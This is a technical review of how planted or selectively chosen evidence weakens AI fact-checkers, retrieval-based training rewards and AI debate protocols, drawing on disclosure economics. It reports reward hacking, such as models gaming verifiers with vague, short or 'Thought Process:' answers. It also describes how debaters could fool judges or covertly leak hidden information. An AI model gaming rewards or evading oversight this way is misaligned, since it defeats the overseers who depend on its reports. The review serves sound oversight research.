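GLAD depends on genuine sentences being the majority and resembling each other. If planted sentences filled most of the 20 places, the filter would presumably treat them as the genuine group and remove the real evidence. It also has no way to recognise selective evidence, and it might discard a correct minority finding because it differs from the rest. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary did not know about the filter, that one model wrote all the planted text, and that their verifier was a small classifier and not a large language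 model. They call a test against an adversary who adapts to the filter the most pressing next step. (Certified defences, the kind that come with a guarantee, take a different approach.)

Few other attacks have a matching defence. In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted 53 attacks on fact-checkers and found defences against only 13 of them. Thirteen of the 53 attacks targeted evidence, and two of those had a defence. One of these two attacks adds neutral material to distract the search, and the other removes parts of genuine evidence, so neither defence was designed for planted falsehoods. Splitting a claim into sub-claims and checking each one gives some resistance to generic planted text, but not to text aimed at the sub-claims, as the Fact2Fiction attack showed on two such systems.

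### When the verifier supplies the reward

Developers also use verifiers to train other models, using their scores instead of human ratings in reinforcement learning. A verifier's mistake can then affect far more than one verdict because it changes the model being trained, and later correcting the document that misled the verifier does not undo the training.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, describe a simple version that they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

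1. Before training, the researchers search the web for up to ten pages relevant to each training question, using a reference answer as the query. They store the pages and drop any question with fewer than three.
2. During training, the model writes several answers to the question.
3. For each answer, a BM25 search picks the eight best-matching passages from the stored pages.
4. A verifier model reads the question, the whole answer and the eight passages, and looks for contradictions.
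5. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
6. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer out of four earns 1, it scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first.

A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. No step extracts individual claims, whereas VeriScore, an alternative reward, extracts them and scores the response by the share that the evidence supports. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as its representative baselines, which suggests that they have become standard points of comparison.

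When Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with no known adversary, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The share of short answers that were incorrect fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model learned to say "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. Its biographies contained fewer than half as many claims as before, but almost as many correct ones (8.6, down from 8.8). Its average score on ten tests of general ability was essentially unchanged.

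Even here, the model found ways to raise its measured score without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. When the penalty for drifting was too weak, it wrote very short answers that gave the verifier little to contradict. Under VeriScore, it learned to make vague statements that were trivially true.

### How a planted document could become a rewarded answer

What follows is an inference from the reward rule, because Chen and colleagues did not test planted documents. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in training and describes no test with a corrupted document pool.

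Suppose the training question is whether the medicine causes fainting, and the stored pages include a planted one saying that it does not. If the verifier follows its instructions and penalises every contradiction, the rewards depend on which passages the search returns:

| Passages retrieved | "Yes" (correct) | "No" (wrong) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine and planted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
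| Planted only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One planted passage is enough to stop the correct answer from being rewarded. Teaching the model the false answer is harder, because the adversary must also keep genuine passages out of the results. It is easier to teach the model to say nothing about the medicine, which might satisfy someone who wanted to hide the side effect.

Storing the retrieved pages can both limit and prolong an attack. Chen and colleagues searched with a reference answer, which should favour pages that agree with it and so offer some protection if the answer is correct. A page planted after the search would have no effect, but a planted page that the search retrieved would stay in the store throughout training, even if its publisher took it down the next day.

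Selective evidence could have a similar effect. A small study that found no fainting does not strictly contradict the claim that the medicine sometimes causes it. A verifier that treated the study as a contradiction would penalise the correct answer because of genuine evidence.

Planted text can influence some rewards more directly. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, build the marking scheme itself from retrieved passages. For questions that need long answers, their system searches repeatedly, extracts short factual statements, merges duplicates and labels each statement as vital or merely useful. The reward is the weighted share of these statements that an answer contains. The system checks that passages are relevant and suitably dated, and that each statement helps to answer the question, but it does not separately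 check whether the statement is true.

If a scheme gave equal weight to three genuine statements and one planted falsehood, a complete and honest answer would earn 0.75, while an answer that added the falsehood would earn 1. The falsehood could therefore earn a reward even with genuine documents in the pool. This too is an inference, and it does not apply to the short questions in their system, which use existing answer keys.

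### What experiments on faulty rewards suggest

*SOAR* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which replaced some of the correct evidence that search agents retrieved during training with misleading text. The rate at which one agent, Search-R1, fabricated evidence rose by 2.15%, compared with 0.33% for the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to noisy training, which teaches agents to distrust outside sources. If so, contaminated evidence could do harm even when the model never learns the planted claim. But the experiment supports the inference above only indirectly, and the effect was small.

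Research on other faulty verifiers suggests that the overall error rate is a poor predictor of how much damage the errors do. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of maths questions reduced a model's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. When researchers trained a model against a judge that tended to approve any answer that began like a piece of reasoning, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

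Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by making an arithmetic verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model being trained learned to start its answers that way, and its accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", it learned to write code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. A verifier flaw that rarely came up at the start of training could still cause a collapse.

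Some persistent errors do not grow like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined code tests that always accepted certain wrong programs. The model received rewards for those programs, but it did not produce them more often during training, and it still improved.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell harmful verifiers from harmless ones before training. They used a task in which software could calculate the true quality of every answer, and measured how often each faulty verifier preferred the worse of two answers. A verifier that ignored irrelevant padding preferred the worse answer 21% of the time. A model trained with it scored 0.94 by the verifier's measure, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A verifier that was missing one rule preferred the worse answer at most about 4% of the time and did no measurable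 harm. The researchers tested only small models and mainly one kind of task, and the size of the damage varied between set-ups.

Like the missing rule, a planted document affects only the questions it covers, but on those it could make the verifier prefer the worse answer every time. An average over all questions would hide this, so a developer who runs such a check on a retrieval-based reward should look at results for individual questions, especially those that someone has a motive to influence.

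The closest parallel among the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This suggests that documents planted by an outsider would do limited damage to a model's general accuracy but might teach it the wrong answer to the targeted questions. The problem would be worse if the model could publish to the web during training, the case that worried Nakano and colleagues, because the error would no longer be fixed and the model could trigger it at any time.

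## What debate theorems guarantee when the evidence is corrupted

Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to look for what a lone verifier missed. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, the debater defending the correct answer can win whatever the other side does. But the proofs define "correct" by the answers participants get when they look things up, so if those answers are false, the proofs don't guarantee that a debater defending the truth can win.

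### Two provers, a verifier and an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out the model that much of the later theory uses. The debaters are two powerful provers, A and B, and the judge is a verifier with far less time. All three can ask yes-or-no questions of an oracle, an outside source of answers whose workings none of them can inspect. The oracle mainly stands for human judgement, but in the paper it also covers other outside feedback, such as "results from a search query".

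A procedure M defines the question under debate. M is a list of instructions that consults the oracle, and the correct answer is whatever M would output if someone ran it in full, which the judge has no time to do. For the medicine, M could find every study of fainting in the pool, ask the oracle whether each one reports the effect, and answer "yes" if more than half do. With 14 positive studies out of 20, M outputs "yes".

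A claims that the answer is "yes" and B disputes it. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is "yes", an honest A convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is "no", an honest B keeps the probability that the judge says "yes" to at most *s*, whatever A does.

Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, *c* can be 1 and *s* can be 0, so the honest debater always wins.

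### Cross-examination

The simplest protocol that achieves this is a form of cross-examination:

1. A writes out a complete run of M, including every question to the oracle, every answer and the final result.
2. B names one step that A got wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it, with at most one question to the oracle. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins otherwise.

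If A claims "yes" when the correct answer is "no", at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by running M. If A's run is correct, B has nothing to point to. (The name comes from a more general rule that lets participants question separate copies of a debater, which can't coordinate their answers.)

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats the procedure as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits, and shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate that B disputes, one gives the value A wrote for it, and two give the gate's inputs. At most two of the 23 bits come from the evidence, and often none do, because a gate's inputs may be the outputs of other gates.

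A single false entry can change the verdict because the judge never reads the rest of the evidence and so can't use it to correct the error. Suppose B disputes an AND gate whose true inputs are 0 and 1, and A correctly wrote 0. If the judge's copy of the evidence wrongly shows 1 and 1, the judge will conclude that the gate should output 1, and A will lose despite making no mistake.

### When everyone consults the same corrupted source

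Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave the case of an oracle that gives wrong answers as an open problem. They do not state the consequences described here and in the next subsection, which are inferred from their definitions.

Their theorems relativise, meaning that they hold for any oracle, so they still hold if a corrupted source replaces a sound one, as long as everyone uses it. The protocol then correctly decides what M outputs on the corrupted source, which may differ from what M would output on the sound one. If an adversary plants nine null studies in the pool, the count becomes 14 against 15 and M outputs "no". In the theorem's sense, the honest debater is now the one arguing "no", and it can always win. A debater that remembered the real medical literature and argued "yes" would have to omit or misreport some planted studies, and its opponent could point to a step where it did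 so.

Shared corruption is harmless only when M gives the same output on both sources. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a computation as ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In the medicine example, three of the 20 answers could be false and a majority would still be "yes", but a fourth false answer would leave only ten "yes" answers. The count can therefore withstand errors in up to 15% of its answers. That limit is a share of the answers M uses, so the retrieved share is a better guide than the contamination rate to whether corruption exceeds it.

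Chen, Kalai and Xi introduced robustness for a different purpose. They doubt that real debaters will be equally capable or that one of them will be truthful, so they designed protocols with a single prover, in which the judge checks a sample of the prover's lookups. The number of checks grows roughly as 1/ε. The judge still compares the sampled lookups with a trustworthy oracle.

### When only some participants see false answers

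Suppose the debaters read the genuine pool, but the judge's search wrongly reports that one of the 14 positive studies found nothing. A writes a perfect run ending in "yes". If B knows or guesses where the judge's search is wrong, it can dispute that entry, and A loses. Yet the false answer would not have changed the output of M, because 13 out of 20 is still a majority. Cross-examination can therefore be more fragile than the procedure it is meant to check. (Some experiments have given judges a checking tool that is sometimes wrong.)

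A could protect itself by writing what the judge will find instead of what is true, and training would encourage this because the reward depends on the judge's verdict. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's training set-up, debaters predict how human raters would answer the oracle's questions, and only the judge consults real raters. Debaters that learned to predict a judge with a corrupted source would behave as if they used that source too.

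If both debaters share a corrupted source and only the judge has a clean one, the judge could discover the error with one query but may never make that query, because neither debater has much reason to dispute an entry that its own search confirms. The protocol in *Refereed Learning* (2025) has the same weakness. Its verifier needs just one query because it accepts any oracle answer the provers agree on and consults the oracle only if they differ. This works when one prover is reliable, but not when both repeat the same planted document.

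The judge can reduce this risk by also checking some undisputed entries at random. If nine of 29 studies are planted, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 87% of the time.

When only one debater sees false answers, the outcome depends on which debater it is. The theorems protect an honest debater against every possible opponent, so false evidence does no harm if only the debater defending the wrong answer has it. But if A is defending a false "yes" and B's search returns the same falsehoods that A wrote down, B sees nothing to dispute and loses, even though the judge's source is clean. Separate pools make it harder to mislead both debaters, but an adversary who wants a particular false verdict may only need to mislead the debater who would oppose it.

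### Small biases and the Lipschitz condition

People disagree and search results vary, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also consider an oracle whose answers are partly random. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine the results. Suppose A leaves out a study, claiming a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes this, human raters examine the study, and A wins only if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

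Slight errors at many steps could add up to a wrong verdict, so the theorem limits how sensitive M can be to them. M is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every oracle answer by at most δ changes the probability that M outputs "yes" by less than K × δ. If M picked one of the 20 medicine studies at random and reported its finding, K would be about 1. If errors accumulate at every step, K can grow with the number of steps, and debate then saves the judge little or no work.

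The proof allows for a bias of up to 1/(150K) in each answer. With K = 1, that is two thirds of a percentage point, and it changes the final probability by less than that. This is small compared with the gap the theorem requires, where M outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time if that is correct and less than one third of the time if it is not. To check answers this strictly, the judge needs about 20 million samples per disputed step when K = 1, according to the protocol's formula. The constants were presumably chosen to simplify the proof, so the sample count is not an estimate of what a practical system would need.

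A planted document can cause a much larger error than the slight bias the theorem allows. The Lipschitz condition limits how far the verdict can move to K times the largest shift in any single answer. If a planted document turns one answer from a certain "yes" into a certain "no", that shift is 1, so for K ≥ 1 the condition places no limit on the verdict.

The judge also cannot remove a shared bias by asking more often. Suppose 75% of well-informed raters would find the caffeine study flawed, but only 60% do so after all of them have read the same misleading page. An average over 100 raters will typically fall within about five percentage points of 60%, and an average over 10,000 within about half a point, so adding raters would only make the judge more confident in the wrong figure. Averaging shrinks independent errors roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of answers, but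 it does not reduce an error that all the answers share.

Using several AI models instead of people may not help either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than people's. According to a post of the same title, existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Obfuscated arguments

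Cross-examination also assumes that B can find A's error. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this assumption often failed in debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a dishonest debater can also insist that a long, correct argument contains an error somewhere. They concluded that judges can trust only arguments that are small enough for random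 checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

Obfuscation can defeat debate even when every answer from the oracle is true. A contaminated pool might put an honest debater in a similar position if the debater had good reason to think some documents were planted but could not say which. Making A write out the full run of M avoids obfuscation, but the run may be very long, and every step must be simple enough for a person to judge.

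### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to avoid both the hidden errors and the full written run. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She gains if she correctly predicts the direction of his error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has little to gain from challenging him. In the last round, the oracle's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

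Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies show to be effective. Changing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4. In the medicine example, overturning four of the 14 favourable studies is enough, so ρ = 3.5. With a bare majority of 50 studies out of 99, overturning one is enough, so ρ = 50.

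A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem. Stability matters only for getting the protocol to accept true claims. An honest Bob can still win on average against false claims when the argument is unstable, but the protocol will reject true claims that have no stable argument.

Prover-estimator debate still assumes a trustworthy oracle, because the last round depends on the oracle's answer. Stability gives some protection against scattered errors. If each of the 20 medicine answers had a 5% chance of being false, the verdict would change at most 17.5% of the time. But stability gives no protection against an adversary who chooses four studies and falsifies all of them.

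A low ρ can be misleading about this risk. If a conclusion depends entirely on one document, it is wrong exactly as often as that document is, so ρ = 1, the lowest value possible for a conclusion that depends on evidence at all. Yet an adversary needs to corrupt only that document to change the conclusion. Stability measures how easily an error can go unnoticed among many subclaims, not how many documents an adversary would have to corrupt.

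### A protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. They repeat this with each chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check against the oracle.

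Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of papers support her, and lists two thirds of them as supporting. At least a quarter of the listed papers are then wrongly included, so checking one at random catches her with probability at least 1/4. With *d* levels of subclaims, the probability is at least 1/ρ^*d*, where 1/ρ is the minimum chance of picking a false item at each level. At ρ = 4, repeating a one-level debate 11 times would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time, while a five-level debate would need about 3,070 repetitions. Checking everything would still take far more work, since five levels would contain 9.5 billion items if each claim depended on 99 papers or subclaims.

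Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol for every individual question, so each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee against false claims, which holds on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can use substantially fewer queries if it treats human judgement as a black box.

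The final check still assumes a trustworthy oracle. If everyone shares a corrupted source, honesty again means reporting that source accurately. But the protocol has an advantage over cross-examination when the debaters' source is corrupted and the judge's is clean. In cross-examination, B has to name the error. Here, Bob chooses among the subclaims at random, so he doesn't need to know which are false. If a planted document leads Alice to a wrong conclusion and Bob believes it too, the protocol is as likely to catch the error as it would be to catch a deliberate lie. This follows from the proof, although the paper does not discuss planted documents.

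### Allowing for a limited number of false answers

One proposal does relax the assumption. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, lets Bob mark the oracle's answers to at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable and replace them with whatever he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument for her claim survived every such replacement.

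It is hard to decide which questions ε should be measured over. If ε is a fraction of the questions people ordinarily ask, debaters may steer towards the rare ones on which the oracle is wrong. Measuring it over the whole pool causes a similar problem. In a pool of 10,000 documents, an allowance of 0.2% would let Bob replace the answers for all 20 genuine studies of the medicine, and Alice could not prove anything. An allowance of 15% of those 20 studies would let him replace only three, and the verdict would still be correct. But the designer would then have to justify assuming that an adversary can corrupt no more than three.

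In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no ground truth. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of them. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then reduce it slightly. This bases the allowance on what the protocol can tolerate rather than on what an adversary can do.

### What truthful debaters can still convey

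Even with a sound oracle and a correct verdict, a debater has some freedom over what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, a question the judge never asked. (Economists have studied a related question, which is when competition leads informed parties to disclose everything.)

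The paper also describes a search with several correct answers. If a debater looks more often in one half of the list, the correct item it returns can reveal a hidden fact. In the medicine debate, 14 studies report fainting, and a debater asked for one could choose any of them. If it always chose studies of the same manufacturer's version, the judge might blame that manufacturer, even though every citation was accurate and the verdict was right.

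The main theorem covers a slightly different tactic, in which the debater shifts each reported probability by a small amount, Δ, up or down depending on the hidden fact. The reports are slightly inaccurate but stay within the stochastic protocol's tolerance for noise. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is now about 150 × K, the shifts barely affect who wins. The information they reveal grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a ceiling. With K = 1, the largest shift in this range is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ² × T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, but the tactic appears to matter mainly in very long interactions, whereas choosing which accurate study to cite needs only one round.

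As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opposing debater challenge a persistent shift over the last W rounds, even if no single report is far enough off to dispute. The guarantee covers shifts of at least 1/(*d*√W), so it reaches below 1/(16*d*) only when W exceeds 256, and longer windows give the judge more work. The check also tests only reported probabilities, so a debater that kept citing accurate studies of one manufacturer's version would pass.

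## When opposing parties reveal the truth by choosing evidence

The theorems on debate mostly concern a judge who consults an outside source. They don't cover parties who hold genuine documents and decide which ones to show. Economists have studied that situation since about 1980, usually with salesmen, litigants or firms in place of AI debaters. Their main result is that even a selfish party may end up disclosing everything, but this depends on assumptions that adversarial curation can break.

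### Why silence can give the truth away

Suppose a manufacturer has run a trial that counted how many patients in every thousand fainted after taking its medicine. The result is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the judge knows that the trial took place. The manufacturer wants the judge to believe the number is as low as possible. It can publish the result or withhold it, but can't alter it.

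If manufacturers always kept quiet, the judge would assume the average result of 2. A manufacturer with a 0 or 1 would do better by publishing. Silence would now mean 2, 3 or 4, with an average of 3, so a manufacturer with a 2 would publish too. That leaves 3 and 4, which average 3.5, so a manufacturer with a 3 would also publish. A judge who follows this reasoning takes silence to mean 4, so a manufacturer gains nothing by withholding its result.

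Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in which a salesman has several pieces of data on a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. If the buyer responds rationally to every report, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase, even without an opponent.

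The buyer needs to know when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that the model is extreme in this respect, because it lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." By contrast, a debater that has searched a large pool of evidence can always claim that it found nothing.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose a medicine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and half of all trials are inconclusive. The manufacturer then stays silent after 75% of trials (the 50% that are inconclusive and the 25% with bad results), and the medicine is safe in a third of those cases. When the manufacturer is silent about an unsafe medicine, even a rational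 judge would therefore give it a one-in-three chance of being safe, whereas with full unravelling the judge would have known it was unsafe.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what each party wants may not need competition, and can rely on scepticism alone. Competition is not generally enough for a judge who lacks these advantages, but it can compensate if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

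Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the key condition for the truth to be fully revealed, which is that some party wants it known, whatever it is. If the judge is about to reach a wrong verdict, the party that would lose from the mistake holds evidence that would correct it, and so presents that evidence. The judge can take each document at face value and doesn't have to work out why anyone stayed silent. When two debaters defend opposite answers, one of them always gains from the correct verdict.

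This argument holds only if nobody can forge evidence, the opponent has the missing evidence, and the judge can read and understand it. Planting documents breaks the first condition, hiding them breaks the second, and flooding (producing more material than anyone can read) breaks the third.

### Someone with an opposing interest must hold the evidence

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared two opposing parties with a neutral arbitrator who investigates alone. The opposing parties did better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as they were. The advantage came from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side proves its case.

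In an invented example of how this can work, the answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". When it is "yes", the debater for "yes" finds proof 90% of the time. When it is "no", the debater for "no" finds proof only 30% of the time. If neither finds proof, the answer is "yes" in one case out of eight, because the debater for "yes" would probably have found proof if the answer were "yes". A judge who rules "no" whenever neither finds proof is wrong in 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator who finds the answer 60% of the time, and guesses otherwise, is wrong in 20%.

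Now suppose an adversary hides most of the documents that support "yes", so that the debater arguing for "yes" finds proof only 10% of the time. If the judge doesn't know this and still treats silence as evidence against "yes", the error rate rises from 5% to 45%. If the investigator's success rate when the answer is "yes" also fell to 10%, the investigator would be wrong 32.5% of the time. The burden of proof made debate more accurate than the investigator when the judge knew how well each side could search, but less accurate when the judge was wrong about this.

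Competition can also fail without an adversary if each party can provide evidence only about its own side. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company decides whether to publish a test that tells customers whether its own drug will work for them. The table shows the share of customers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

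| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if they both published than if neither did. But each sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes and customers learn nothing. Customers can't take silence as a sign of bad results, because the companies decide whether to publish before they know the results. If each company could also publish a test of its rival's drug, it would want to, and customers would learn everything.

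The general condition is that the information environment is "Blackwell-connected", meaning that whatever the other parties disclose, each party can on its own give the judge any larger body of information that all of them could provide together. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that under this condition, competition can't leave the judge with strictly less information than the parties would have revealed by colluding. Without it, competition does leave the judge with less for some combinations of the parties' goals.

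A shared pool meets this condition if either debater can cite any document in it. Separate pools can fail it because each debater may hold documents that the other can't produce. A cap on quotations, like the 250 characters per turn in Michael and colleagues' debates, can also violate it because one debater can't show as much as two. Separate pools make it harder for a planted document to reach both debaters, but they also make it easier for evidence to stay hidden.

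This problem should be smaller in a zero-sum debate, where the debaters can't both gain by keeping quiet. It could return if they shared some other goal, such as finishing quickly. The theorem also covers only parties who choose at the same time. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties take turns, each may stay silent because it fears that disclosing something will lead the others to reveal something worse.

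Adding debaters doesn't reliably help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies parties who must pay to disclose evidence. Under some conditions, each party discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more, and an extra party can leave the judge worse off. This does not happen when parties instead pay to conceal or falsify evidence. A debater that can search and quote only a limited amount is probably closer to the first case.

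### The judge must be able to take it in

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that a party can at worst provide no information, and cannot drown out what another party reveals, for instance by sending many useless messages. This is a strong assumption when the judge has time to read only five documents.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A judge who instead treats the items shown as a random sample can reach a badly mistaken conclusion.

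Suppose each of the 20 medicine studies has a 30% chance of finding no fainting if the medicine causes it, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Five studies drawn at random, all null, would favour "no" by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. But an adviser who can choose from all 20 can find five null studies about 76% of the time even if the medicine causes fainting, and almost always if it doesn't. The adviser's ability to show five therefore favours "no" by only about 1.3 to 1.

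An opponent with the same allowance can reply with five positive studies. The judge then sees five studies on each side, which is also what they would see if there were six positive studies and fourteen null ones. The opponent has kept the evidence from looking one-sided, but the judge still doesn't know which side has more studies.

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the debate rules that lead such a judge to the fewest wrong verdicts. In their model, five independent facts each favour one side or the other, and the correct verdict goes to the side with at least three. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie about them, but the judge can hear only two arguments, each revealing one fact. The table shows how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to a wrong verdict under the best rule for each format.

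| Format | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters present one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents an argument and the other replies | 3 |

An opponent therefore helps only if it can hear the first argument before replying. The rule for deciding who wins also greatly affects how often the judge is wrong. If a lone debater wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the judge is wrong in 10 combinations. The best rule for a lone debater reduces this to four by requiring both facts to come from the same group, either facts 1, 2 and 3 or facts 4 and 5. A debater with at least three favourable facts always has two in the same group, so the judge is wrong only when the debater has exactly two favourable facts and they share a group.

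In the best debate format that includes a reply, the strength of the reply depends on the argument it answers, even though the facts are independent and carry equal weight. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, only fact 2 can defeat an argument based on fact 1. If the second debater replies with anything else, the judge treats fact 2 as conceded. People may reason in a similar way. Asked to rebut evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, half of 38 students chose evidence from Manila over equally good evidence from Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. If an adversary had hidden the evidence from Manila, a judge who reasons this way would wrongly treat the debater's failure to find it as a concession.

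A different format avoids all mistakes. One debater lists three facts that it says favour its side, and the other wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. For the medicine, the debater arguing "yes" would list 11 of the 20 studies, and its opponent would have to find one on the list that reported no fainting. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this format but set it aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. The format resembles the cross-examination protocol from the theory of debate.

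The judge would need to read at most one study, so flooding the judge would achieve little. An adversary could still flood the debaters, who have to know all the evidence. Everyone must also agree on which studies count. Nine planted null studies would defeat the honest debater here too, by leaving it one study short of a majority.

A judge can also save effort by checking claims at random. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a single speaker who can say anything and a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one of their examples, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the former bosses. If the employer hears both claims and then chooses a boss at random, the employer has a 50% chance of catching an applicant who lied about one job.

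With the best rule, the listener is wrong at most a third of the time. Suppose that a share δ of requests are justified. Refusing every request is wrong δ of the time. Checking one claim at random never rejects a justified request and accepts an unjustified one at most half the time, so it is wrong at most (1 − δ)/2 of the time. The smaller of these two figures is highest when δ is one third, where both equal one third. That is a high error rate for a safety protocol, but the method requires no opponent and only one check. Like the debate theorems, the result assumes that the check returns the truth.

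### Nobody must be able to forge the evidence

Unravelling works because a manufacturer with a bad result can't publish a good one. If anyone can produce a favourable document, the judge can no longer learn much from whether one is presented.

Economists have studied milder forms of this problem. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) considers a sponsor who commissions a study and has some chance of influencing the report. A higher chance of influence can even leave the judge better off, presumably because the sponsor then has to commission a more informative study to be believed. This benefit depends on the judge knowing how likely interference is, so it offers little reassurance when an unknown outsider may have planted a page.

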